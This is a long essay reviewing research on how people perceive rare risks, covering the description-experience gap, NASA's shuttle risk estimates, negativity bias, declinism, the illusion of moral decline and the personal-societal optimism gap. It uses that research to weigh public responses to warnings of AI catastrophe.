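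Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's objection that the description-experience gap comes from sampling error. On that view, people who sample may respond sensibly to what they have seen, and their choices need no separate theory. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found the objection largely right. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, and in 36% of the trials where people controlled their own sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. A gap remained even when experimenters had almost eliminated sampling error.

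The gap is also smaller than the original experiment suggested. It averaged 36 percentage points in that experiment but 9.7 points in the meta-analysis. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and almost disappeared when both options were risky. The effect is therefore real for choices like whether to live on a flood plain, provided the alternative is safe.

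### Floods, volcanoes and false security

People get even fewer draws with real disasters. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance in any year. If the years are independent, 74% of people with a 30-year mortgage will pay it off without seeing one.

Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) examines flood insurance purchases in the United States. The number of policies in flooded communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell back to its old level over roughly a decade. One flood usually changes the chance of another very little, so households probably misjudged the risk before the flood, just after it, or both. The rise and fall alone does not show whether they normally buy too little insurance or briefly buy too much, because that also depends on the actual risk and the price of the policy.

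Other groups forget in the same way. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff) cites a study of nearly 1,300 settlements in which people moved to safer ground after major floods but drifted back toward the river in the second generation. It also reports that drivers speed less often for about two months after a severe collision. Some lessons last longer, particularly when people avoid whatever hurt them and so never learn that it is usually safe. People who lived through the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards. Experience can therefore make people too cautious if they were among the few whom a rare disaster hit.

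A long period without a disaster can lead people to discount warnings about it. Nearly 800,000 people live in the area most exposed to an eruption of Mount Vesuvius, despite dire forecasts from volcanologists and cash offers to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never seen it erupt. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that this makes residents take the warnings less seriously. In experiments, people give a warning less weight if it arrives after a run of safe choices than if it comes at the start.

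*Normalcy bias* is the tendency to assume, even after a warning, that life will go on as usual. The term is easy to misuse, because staying put isn't always a mistake. When three out of four tornado warnings were false, a person who ignored one would probably have been unharmed, though taking shelter could still have been wise. People living near Vesuvius may also believe the forecasts but stay because of their jobs and families. To show that their beliefs are biased, a researcher would need to ask them how likely they think an eruption is.

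### NASA's estimates for the shuttle

Organisations can also mistake a short run of good luck for safety. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, according to *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) by Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

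The first 24 space shuttle flights all returned before Challenger was lost on the 25th. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99^24, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was 99.98%. Although the two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, 24 safe flights were only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer either one.

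Feynman reported that a range safety officer had examined nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought that the failure rate for mature rockets built with special care might get below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68 missions. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing even one shuttle in 135 missions would have been about 0.1%.

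On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the failure of such a seal destroyed Challenger. Feynman criticised officials for treating flights that survived the damage as evidence that the damage was acceptable. It would have been more careful to count those flights as partial failures, which are much more common than lost shuttles and so provide more information when there have been few flights.

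The managers may have relied on experience and so underweighted a rare event. Feynman also suggested that NASA may have wanted to appear reliable to protect its funding. If so, the estimate of 1 in 100,000 may have been partly meant to win support, and we can't tell how much of the error was in anyone's private judgment.

An outside insurer may see more accidents than any one company and has a reason to charge for the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can make companies more careful, and that this works particularly well for certain catastrophic accidents, where psychological biases are strongest. It applies this argument to companies that build the most advanced AI systems and recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks. But if a kind of accident has never occurred, the insurer has no claims to learn from and must price the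 policy using models and near misses.

### When there is no precedent

People know an unprecedented catastrophe only from descriptions. If they read that it has a 1% chance of happening and treat that figure like the odds in a gamble, they will probably give it too much weight. Detail can add to the effect. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which people judged a general danger more likely after seeing it divided into its parts, such as the separate diseases that second-hand smoke can cause. A writer who lists ten ways civilisation could end may therefore raise readers' estimates of the total risk without giving evidence that it is higher.

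The same readers have also lived through thousands of days on which civilisation did not end. If they treat each day as a random sample of the risk, they will tend to underestimate the danger. A lifetime of such days is weaker evidence of safety than it feels, because a disaster with a 1% chance each year would not occur in 45% of eighty-year lifetimes.

The two findings support opposite conclusions, and neither applies well to a disaster that has never happened. In the experiments, the described probability was true and participants had little reason to doubt it. Nobody can supply such a figure for an event with no past cases, and experts may disagree about it by a factor of a thousand, as they did at NASA. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the gap between description and experience does not address situations in which people have neither experience of a danger nor a usable description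 of its probabilities. They give the example of researchers in Wuhan when the first reports of a new disease appeared.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases they had found would be stronger for hazards without good statistics, such as genetic engineering and nuclear waste. But their evidence that people overestimate rare events in general is open to the regression objection, and their evidence about dramatic events came from familiar causes of death.

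People's past experience may affect how they respond to a danger more than its rarity does. Hertwig and Wulff contrast South Koreans' quick response to COVID-19 with the way they go about their business despite decades of North Korean missile tests. In 2015 the country had come close to an epidemic of MERS, another dangerous coronavirus, and the measures against it had disrupted daily life. South Koreans had learned from the missile tests that an alarming event could pass without harm, and from MERS that a new virus could be serious.

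## Why bad news weighs more than good

People who have never been in a disaster learn about disasters from the news and from each other. If they notice bad news more readily than good, and remember it better, they could come to think the world is more dangerous than it is. Research on negativity bias gives some support to the idea that people notice and remember bad news more. But researchers mostly measured attention, feelings or memory, and rarely asked people how likely they thought anything was.

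### The parts of negativity bias

In 2001 the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divided the bias into four parts:

- *Negative potency*: a bad event has more effect than a good event of the same objective size. Losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases.
- *Negativity dominance*: a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose that losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. Someone who does both on the same day should feel neutral, but under negativity dominance she feels worse off.
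- *Steeper negative gradients*: as an event approaches, a bad one gets worse faster than a good one gets better.
- *Negative differentiation*: people make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones, and have more words for them.

Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four. They point out that brief contact with a cockroach ruins a meal, but no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetising. They call the evidence for steeper gradients minimal. It comes mainly from rats, whose pull away from an electric shock increased more sharply as they got closer than their pull toward food did. In their own study, people also rated a day with one good and one bad event more negatively when it was tomorrow than when it was a month away.

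None of the four is a mistake about probability. Someone may correctly think that AI will probably cure diseases and has a small chance of causing a disaster, and still dislike the whole prospect because the possible disaster spoils it. The gradients were found in rats, so applying them to catastrophes is a stretch, but if they do apply, they would even make a distant danger weigh less than an equally likely one next week.

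*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) makes the broader claim that bad things have larger, more consistent, more varied or more lasting effects than good things. In one diary study it cites, people tended to feel worse the day after a bad day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. The paper's explanation is evolutionary, much like the one in the AEI post.

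Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is uneven. A well-known study found that lottery winners soon got used to their luck while people paralysed in accidents adapted more slowly, but nobody can show that winning a lottery is as large a change as losing the use of one's legs. The reviewers also did not search the literature systematically. They started from about 100 replies to an email they had sent to a psychologists' mailing list, which could have brought in more confirmations than failures. They did look for exceptions, and one of them says in the British Psychological Society's *‘Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things’* that, other things being equal, none has turned up since. Rozin and Royzman are more cautious, accepting that there are some exceptions and that other researchers have documented many positive biases, such as the greater frequency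 of positive words.

Baumeister and colleagues say that many good events can outweigh one bad one, even if a bad event always has a stronger effect than a comparable good one. A person with a strong negativity bias and a mostly pleasant life may therefore still expect things to go well.

### Sweat and clicks

*Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) tested whether people outside Britain and North America also react more to bad news. In the study, 1,156 people in 17 countries wore sensors on their fingers while they watched BBC World News stories on a laptop. Each person saw five international stories and two from their own country, according to *People’s responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market* (Warren, 2019). The good stories included a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild, and the bad ones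 included a UN war crimes investigation.

On average, heart rate variability and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) were both higher during the negative stories, which Soroka and colleagues take as a sign of greater arousal and attention. But individuals differed enormously. When the researchers modelled how each person's body responded as a story became more negative, most people's responses grew, though many people's stayed the same or shrank. Nationality explained little of the variation, and some of the country samples would not have shown a significant bias on their own. A particular reader may therefore not have the bias, even though the average reader does. A person can also react physically to a report about a war crime without changing her mind about how common war crimes are.

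Clicks are a more practical measure of attention. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the records of Upworthy, a website famous for click-bait. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy routinely wrote several headlines for one story and showed them to different visitors at random. Of the 22,743 trials they obtained, the researchers kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines, which had drawn about 2.8 million clicks in total. Since each trial compared headlines for the same story, a difference in clicks could not come from a difference in the events.

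In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes. The average headline got 139 clicks for every 10,000 times the site displayed it, so one more negative word would bring that to about 142. That increase may matter to an editor with millions of visitors, but other features of a headline affect clicks far more. In one trial, all four headlines contained a negative word, and their click rates still ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%.

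The kind of negative word mattered too. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would increase clicks, but these words slightly reduced them. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The result for fear counts against the idea that doom attracts readers, but the researchers counted fearful words on any subject, and probably few Upworthy stories were about the end of the world. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share in public. A later study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, found that people shared negative articles more.

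### From an event to a judged probability

Negativity bias distorts an estimate of danger only if it persists through several steps. Editors choose which events to report, and readers remember some of the reports and turn what they remember into a probability. Suppose a city has 100 bad events and 900 good ones worth reporting in a year. Its newspaper reports half of the bad events and a tenth of the good ones. A reader later remembers 40% of the bad reports and 20% of the good.

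| | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Events reported | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Reports remembered | 20 | 18 | 53% |

The reader remembers 20 of the city's 100 bad events and 18 of its 900 good ones. If she treats her memories as a fair sample, she will conclude that more than half of what happens in the city is bad. But if she knew that she remembers 20% of bad events and only 2% of good ones, because of how selective the newspaper and her memory are, she could work out the true totals from what she remembers. Nobody knows these rates exactly, but most people know that newspapers print bad news more readily than good, and they may allow for it too little or too much. A researcher who has measured only what newspapers print and what readers remember can't tell whether readers correct too little or too much.

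There is good evidence for the reporting step. Combs and Slovic counted newspaper coverage of causes of death and found that some get far more than others. The Upworthy trials show one reason an editor might prefer a negative headline.

Most of the evidence about memory also suggests that bad things weigh more than good ones. Rozin and Royzman describe experiments by Pratto and John in which people named the colour of printed words. They took longer when the word described an undesirable trait than a desirable one, presumably because the meaning distracted them, and afterwards they recalled more of the undesirable traits. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, an article on science communication, describes an experiment in which people passed stories along a chain. They recalled more from stories with bad events, and they retold ambiguous events as bad ones. However,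 the feelings attached to bad memories usually fade faster than those attached to good ones, so a person may remember a disaster well but no longer be upset by it.

Researchers have also measured evaluation, which is how good or bad something seems. *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain* reports that negative pictures produced larger electrical responses in the brain than positive ones, even though both were equally extreme, arousing and frequent in the experiment. The result demonstrates negativity bias clearly, partly because the experimenters held probability constant, but it can't show whether the bias also changes what people expect to happen.

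There is much less evidence for the final step, from memory to probability. The best comes from the studies of causes of death, but people in those studies could draw on deaths among their acquaintances as well as on the news. *Buffering the effects of bad news* notes that reports of immoral acts lower people's belief in the goodness of others, which is at least a change in belief, though not in an estimate of how often something happens.

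No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases for people to recall or for the press to over-report. The press mostly reports warnings and forecasts instead.

### Headlines about an AI catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how such warnings affect readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so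 that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

The catastrophe headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing existential risks. Ratings on a 1-to-5 scale rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a 1-to-10 scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

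People still rated the present harms of AI as more likely than existential ones. Bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical problems remained their most pressing concerns, even among those who had just read about the end of humanity. If the public were always eager to believe predictions of doom, we would expect reading them to change the order, or at least close the gap.

The capability question asked how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can decide that AI is capable of a catastrophe without thinking one any more likely to happen, so the answers don't quite measure perceived probability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and about its impact. Their article plots the answers for each group, but the effects it reports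 for existential risks are only on the capability question, and it doesn't estimate how much the catastrophe headlines changed participants' ratings of the ten-year likelihood.

Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of present harms. Taken literally, this is bizarre, since one of the outcomes is the end of civilisation. Perhaps people used the top of the scale for anything serious, or did not really imagine the worse outcome. Either way, I would hesitate to treat these ratings as careful forecasts.

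The experiments were mainly designed to test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines even slightly increased ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these results leave open whether such talk diverts funding or regulators' attention. The effect of reading five headlines also cannot show what years of coverage would do.

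Campaigners found something similar when they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that concern about AI rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is about extinction. They wanted to know what would mobilise the public, so their results are about worry rather than belief. But warnings of extinction seem to move people less than the prospect of losing a job, even though extinction ought to be about the worst news there is.

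### A danger that is seldom in the news

Someone worried about AI could accept all of this and reply that being drawn to bad news doesn't protect people from a danger the news rarely mentions. I think this is correct, and it fits the finding that people underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes.

The two tendencies can exist in the same person. Rozin and Royzman credit the psychologist Guido Peeters and his colleagues with observing that, because bad events are much rarer than good ones, it makes sense to assume that all is well while watching for signs of danger. Someone who follows this rule will react strongly to a warning such as a siren but won't worry about a danger that gives no sign, such as a silent gas leak.

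Extinction has been a small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort the risks that news articles described, and 3.5% of the labels were for existential risks, compared with 6.1% for risks from the way governments and others regulate AI. A reader who judged danger by the amount of coverage would therefore rank extinction low, as the participants in the Zurich experiments did.

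The share of news coverage given to AI catastrophe doesn't show that people underestimate its likelihood. People's estimates of asthma deaths can be compared with death records, but the right share of coverage for an AI catastrophe depends on how likely one is, which is in dispute. Negativity bias might make each frightening report count for more, but readers could still underestimate the danger if such reports were scarce enough.

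## Belief that the world is getting worse

*Declinism* is the belief that society or the world is getting worse, whether or not measured trends agree. Critics of catastrophe warnings can cite it to argue that people who mistake progress for decline may also wrongly expect disaster.

Someone who says the world is getting worse may mean that things have got worse since some earlier date, that they will keep getting worse, or that they will end in collapse. Good records can settle the first claim. The second is a forecast of average conditions, and the third is a forecast of a single event.

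### What people tell pollsters

In 2015 YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 countries whether, all things considered, the world was getting better or worse. Only 10% said better. That share was highest in China, at 41%, followed by Indonesia at 23%. In the United States 6% said better and 65% worse, and in France 3% said better and 81% worse.

Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong, because they involve judgments about importance. A person can know that fewer children die than in the past and still think, without making a factual mistake, that climate change matters more.

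People are less gloomy when asked about future living conditions. Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* (2017) asked 26,489 people in 28 countries whether living conditions around the world would get better or worse over the next 15 years, and 35% said better while 29% said worse. Among Americans, 27% said better, over four times the share who had told YouGov that the world was improving. The two questions differ in scope as well as tense, since living conditions are only part of "the world", but the answers suggest that many people who see decline don't expect everything to keep getting worse.

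Ritchie, in *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*, looked for a newer version of the YouGov question and didn't find one. The nearest recent survey is Ipsos' *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025), in which 23,772 adults in 30 countries said whether they would rather be born in 1975 or today. 44% chose 1975, 24% chose today and the rest had no view. South Korea was the only country where more people preferred today. The answers to this question also mix views of the past with expectations about the future. A baby born in 2025 will probably live most of its life after 2050, so someone who dreads the second half of the century has a reason to choose 1975 even if she thinks life has improved so far.

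The same people compared particular aspects of life in their own country.

| | Better in 1975 | Better in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 24% | 52% |
| Education | 35% | 40% |
| Living standards | 38% | 38% |
| Living without fear of war | 40% | 23% |
| Safety on the streets | 55% | 20% |
| Happiness | 55% | 16% |
| The environment | 61% | 18% |

People favoured the present by two to one on healthcare, so they don't simply dislike it. In South Korea, 85% thought that their healthcare had improved, compared with 21% in Hungary. At least some of these answers look like attempts to judge real conditions, though most people in these countries were born after 1975 and can't remember that year.

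### Questions with a right answer

Other surveys test people's knowledge of global trends. For Gapminder's *Misconception Study 2017*, pollsters asked people in 14 rich countries 12 factual questions, each with three possible answers. People got an average of 2.2 right, while random guessing would give an average of 4. Fifteen percent got every question wrong, compared with the roughly 0.8% expected from random guessing, or (2/3)^12. People who merely lacked knowledge would have scored better, so many respondents must have held false beliefs.

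The worst-known example is extreme poverty. Ipsos (2017), which ran the test in 12 of the countries, reported that 61% of people thought the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had almost doubled in 20 years. Another 32% thought it was about the same, and 7% gave the right answer, that it had almost halved. Chance would have produced 33%. The true fall was steeper than any of the answers allowed, from 29.5% in 1997 to 9.1% in 2017, according to Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world’s population living in extreme poverty has…*

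The 28-country survey, which included poorer countries, had similar but less extreme results. In that survey, 20% of people knew that extreme poverty had fallen, and 52% thought it had risen. On child mortality in developing countries, which had halved, people did slightly better than chance, with 39% right. Only 23% thought it had risen, so most of those who answered wrongly did not believe the opposite. On average, people estimated that about 38% of the world's one-year-olds had received any vaccination, when the true figure was 85%. A true figure this high leaves more room to guess too low than too high, but even random guesses between 0 and 100 would have averaged 50.

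Gapminder also tried a thirteenth question, about what climate experts forecast, but left it out of the scores because 87% of people got it right. The correct answer was the worrying one. Pessimists will look ignorant on a quiz made up mostly of good news, but they might look better informed than they are on a quiz about real dangers.

Some of the recent pessimism also has a basis. The World Bank's *Global Progress* reports that about 800 million people are extremely poor, and that there would be 150 million fewer if progress had not slowed in the last decade. Mortality among children under five is falling at the slowest rate on record. Conditions are still improving, so the people who thought that poverty had doubled were still wrong, but a forecast of stagnation is more reasonable now than it would have been in 2017.

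### Do the facts make people hopeful?

Better-informed people were more hopeful in the 2017 Ipsos survey, which had eight knowledge questions. According to Our World in Data's *Optimism and Pessimism* (2018), only 17% of those who got none right expected the world to be better off in the future, compared with 62% of those who got more than five right, though the top band in Ipsos' report starts at five. This correlation alone does not show that pessimism comes from not knowing the facts, or that learning them would reduce it.

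But the survey pooled countries that differ in both knowledge and hope. In Kenya, 18% of people got at least five answers right, 1% got none, and 68% expected living conditions around the world to improve. In Japan, 1% got at least five right, 48% got none, and 10% expected improvement. If knowledge made no difference to expectations within each country, and we pooled 1,000 people from each, the best-informed group would contain 180 Kenyans and 10 Japanese, and about 65% of it would be hopeful. The worst-informed group would contain 10 Kenyans and 480 Japanese, and about 11% of it would be hopeful. This gap is even larger than the one in the survey, although learning the facts made nobody in the example more hopeful. Kenyans may have both learned the facts and become hopeful by watching conditions improve around them.

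Optimism could also raise people's scores, because a cheerful person who doesn't know what has happened to poverty will tend to guess, correctly, that it fell. In its summary of the survey, Ipsos notes that the best informed were more hopeful about their own future too. Knowing about child mortality in poor countries is unlikely to make a person expect a better life for her own family, whereas living in a fast-growing country or having a sunny temperament would explain both. Our World in Data warns that the correlation doesn't establish a cause, and says it knows of no study that tested for one. A researcher could run such a test by giving the facts to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone for a forecast.

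### The illusion of moral decline

For the most thorough study of declinism, *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) searched the archives of major polling organisations for questions about whether people had become more or less honest, kind or ethical. They found 177 such questions, which pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. (The Prindle Institute (2023) misread this as 84% of people.) The share who saw decline was about the same whichever year the pollsters asked. A majority also saw decline on 86% of another 58 questions, which pollsters had put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

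The Americans made some exceptions. For example, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said the same about the treatment of gay people. Respondents also saw more decline over longer periods, as they would if they believed the decline was continuous.

The psychologists then asked participants to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one sample of 698 Americans, the average rating was 4.91 for the year 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Liberals also saw a decline, but a smaller one than conservatives did. Participants blamed the decline both on individuals getting worse as they aged and on worse generations replacing better ones.

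Mastroianni and Gilbert tested whether morality had declined by using a second archive, of survey questions about the present. Pollsters had asked people whether they had been mugged in the past year, whether others had treated them with respect the day before, or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The archive contained 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from nearly 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. A steady decline in morality should have made these answers worse over time, but on average the year of the survey accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation between answers. The psychologists also cite an analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other, which found that cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017, although most people believe it fell.

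Their proposed explanation combines two biases. People get more bad information than good about strangers, both from the news and from what they themselves notice (*biased exposure*), and bad events fade from memory, or lose their emotional force, faster than good ones (*biased memory*). If a woman hears each year about 60 unkind acts by strangers and 40 kind ones, the present always looks 40% kind to her. Twenty years later, she has forgotten two thirds of the unkind acts from the first year and a quarter of the kind ones. She remembers 20 unkind acts and 30 kind ones, so that year now looks 60% kind. She will see a decline from 60% to 40% even if strangers behaved the same way every year.

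This mechanism only requires bad memories to fade over years. It is therefore consistent with the experiments in which people recalled more bad material than good, because those experiments tested people soon after they had read or heard the material.

The explanation predicts that people should see less decline among those they know, about whom they mostly have positive information, and in the years before their birth, which they can't remember. Both predictions held. People thought individuals they knew had become slightly better since 2005. Asked about people in general, they gave an average rating of 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year they turned 20 and 5.13 for the year they were born, but 5.14 for 20 years before their birth and 5.05 for 40 years before it. They apparently believed the decline began around the time they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) repeated this last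 study with 533 people and found the same pattern.

Mastroianni and Gilbert say that these results make their mechanism a possible cause of the illusion but don't prove that it is the cause. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* proposes a different memory error. Well-read adults, for example, assume that children in their day were well-read too, so today's children seem worse by comparison. People high in a bad trait such as narcissism assume that the children of the past shared it, so they believe less in decline.

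### Is it an illusion?

The main published criticism is *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander doubts that the second archive can support Mastroianni and Gilbert's conclusion. Hardly any of its questions go back to the 1960s or 1970s, and most cover roughly 2000 to 2015, which is not what people usually mean by the good old days. The oldest question asks whether people are afraid to walk alone near home at night. The share who said yes hardly changed, from 34% in the 1960s to 37% today, although violent crime is now about two and a half times as common. Some people may feel as safe as before because they moved to the suburbs.

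He also suspects that "variance explained" makes large changes look small, though he isn't sure of the statistics. The arithmetic supports him. On one of the older questions, the share of Americans who said most people could be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over some 50 years. If the fall was steady and pollsters asked equally often throughout, the variance due to the year is 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019. The variance of all the yes-or-no answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The year therefore explains only 0.8% of the variance, because Americans disagreed with each other in every year far more than the average moved. A fall of 15 percentage points would look like stability by this measure. Where answers split about evenly, a shift of nine points would explain only 0.3%.

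This is a serious problem for the claim that nothing changed, but it doesn't show that morality declined. Answers to the questions could have moved in either direction, and people's trust in others may itself reflect bad news.

Alexander also objects to what the study counts as morality. None of the American questions he looked through was about religion, sex, marriage, drugs or hard work. Someone who learned in the 1940s that good people go to church and stay chaste until marriage can correctly observe that Americans now do less of both. If each generation judges by the standards of its childhood, everyone will see decline from about the time of their birth, even if their memories are accurate. Alexander thinks this fits the data better than biased memory does, because people rated the world slightly lower 40 years before their birth than 20 years before. But that difference was not statistically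 significant in the original study, and Clearer Thinking found the two ratings practically equal. His explanation also works less well for kindness and honesty, which people were asked to rate, than for chastity. So people probably do exaggerate the decline in everyday decency, but the evidence that there has been no decline is weaker than the paper's title implies.

### From averages to catastrophes

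The argument for discounting warnings of catastrophe starts from these findings. People think the world is getting worse when by many measures it has got better, so their picture of the world is too dark. A warning of catastrophe is also a dark picture of the world, so we should give it less credence.

People who are wrong about averages are not necessarily wrong in the same direction about extremes. In a hypothetical country, income grows by 2% a year, but each year there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the country for good. The chance of the disaster happening within 50 years is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). If it does not happen, income will be about 2.7 times as high (1.02^50 = 2.69). A citizen who says every year that people are getting poorer and that the country is in serious danger is wrong about income but right about the danger. Correcting her about income gives her no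 reason to change her mind about the danger.

Including the disaster in the average does not help either. If a country's income grows by 2% a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that the country is destroyed and its income falls to zero, expected income still grows by about 1% a year (1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098). After 50 years it reaches 1.6 times its starting level. "Things are getting better on average" is then true, even though the country has a 39% chance of being destroyed within those 50 years.

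Mastroianni and Gilbert make a similar distinction. Their study is about how ordinary people behave in daily life, and it excludes "the moral extremes", meaning rare heroic deeds and terrible crimes.

The argument does apply when a forecaster predicts collapse because some average is getting worse and must eventually reach a breaking point, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich did when he predicted famine. If the average is improving, the forecaster loses the main reason for the prediction. But warnings about nuclear war, an engineered virus or AI usually start from the observation that people are becoming more capable. Someone can accept every figure about falling poverty and still give such a warning, and may cite the same scientific progress that helped to reduce poverty.

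YouGov, Gapminder and Ipsos asked about trends, living conditions and preferred birth years, but not about the probability of collapse. Asking the same people about both poverty and catastrophe would show whether those who are most wrong about poverty also give the highest chances of catastrophe, but it wouldn't show that their estimates of catastrophe were too high.

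## Optimism about oneself with pessimism about society

Many people who tell pollsters the world is getting worse are fairly content with their own lives. The *personal–societal gap* is the difference between how people rate their own prospects and how they rate those of their country or the world. If people are too optimistic about themselves and too pessimistic about society, it isn't obvious which mistake they would make about a disaster that kills everyone.

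### How big the gap is

In December 2019 the European polling project eupinions interviewed more than 12,000 people across the European Union. *The Optimism Gap* (de Vries and Hoffmann, 2020) reports that 58% were optimistic about their own future and 42% were pessimistic, while 42% were optimistic about their country's future and 58% were pessimistic.

These totals don't show how many people hold both views. At least 16% must have been optimistic about themselves and pessimistic about their country, because 58% were personal optimists and only 42% were optimistic about their country. The share could have been as high as 58%.

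Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) has a more recent comparison, from a survey of 23,642 adults in 30 countries. On average, 66% said 2025 had been a bad year for their country, and 50% said it had been bad for them and their family. The gap varied a lot.

| | Bad year for my country | Bad year for me and my family |
|---|---|---|
| France | 85% | 45% |
| Great Britain | 76% | 42% |
| Netherlands | 60% | 30% |
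| South Korea | 85% | 66% |
| Argentina | 68% | 67% |
| India | 62% | 62% |
| Singapore | 45% | 48% |

People can be gloomy about their own lives and still be more hopeful about themselves than about their country. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, 70% of respondents told Ipsos that the year had been bad for them, and 90% said it had been bad for their country. People can also be gloomy about their own future. In a survey of more than 26,000 EU residents (The Portugal News, 2026), 29% expected their own finances to get worse and only 18% expected their standard of living to improve. In the eupinions survey, 61% of the French were pessimistic about their own future and 69% were pessimistic about France.

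In the United States, the gap is especially wide for crime. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that 49% of Americans thought crime was an extremely or very serious problem in the country, but only 12% thought so about their own area. The difference has averaged 43 percentage points since 2000, according to Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*.

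### How everyone can be right

Harford (2026), in *It's the end of the world as we know it*, grants that it is logically possible for Britain to have a bad year while most Britons have a good one, but thinks a "glitch in the way we think" is a more likely explanation. I think he sets the first explanation aside too quickly.

Suppose that AI will eliminate the jobs of 300 of every 1,000 workers, and that everyone knows which 300. A poll would then show 100% of workers expecting heavy job losses but only 30% expecting to lose their own job, even though nobody is mistaken.

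The gap can be even larger if nobody knows who will be unlucky. Each worker then has a 30% chance of losing their job, so each can reasonably say that they will probably keep it. The pollster will find that all the workers expect heavy losses but none expects to lose their own job. The 300 who do lose their jobs will have predicted wrongly without misjudging the odds.

To find an error, a researcher would have to ask for probabilities. If 1,000 workers expect 30% of their jobs to go, their estimates of their own risk should average 30%. If the average is 10%, their individual risks add up to 100 lost jobs rather than 300, so at least one estimate must be wrong. Even then, the researcher wouldn't know whether people were too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about the economy.

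The same reasoning applies to much of the polling. Serious crime is concentrated in some places, so most Americans can truthfully say that the country has a serious crime problem and their own area doesn't. A government can fall, or a war can start nearby, without most families having a bad year. Ritchie cites a British poll in which 32% of people named immigration as an important issue for the country and 4% said it was important to them personally. She points out that someone can consistently recognise poverty as a national problem without being poor.

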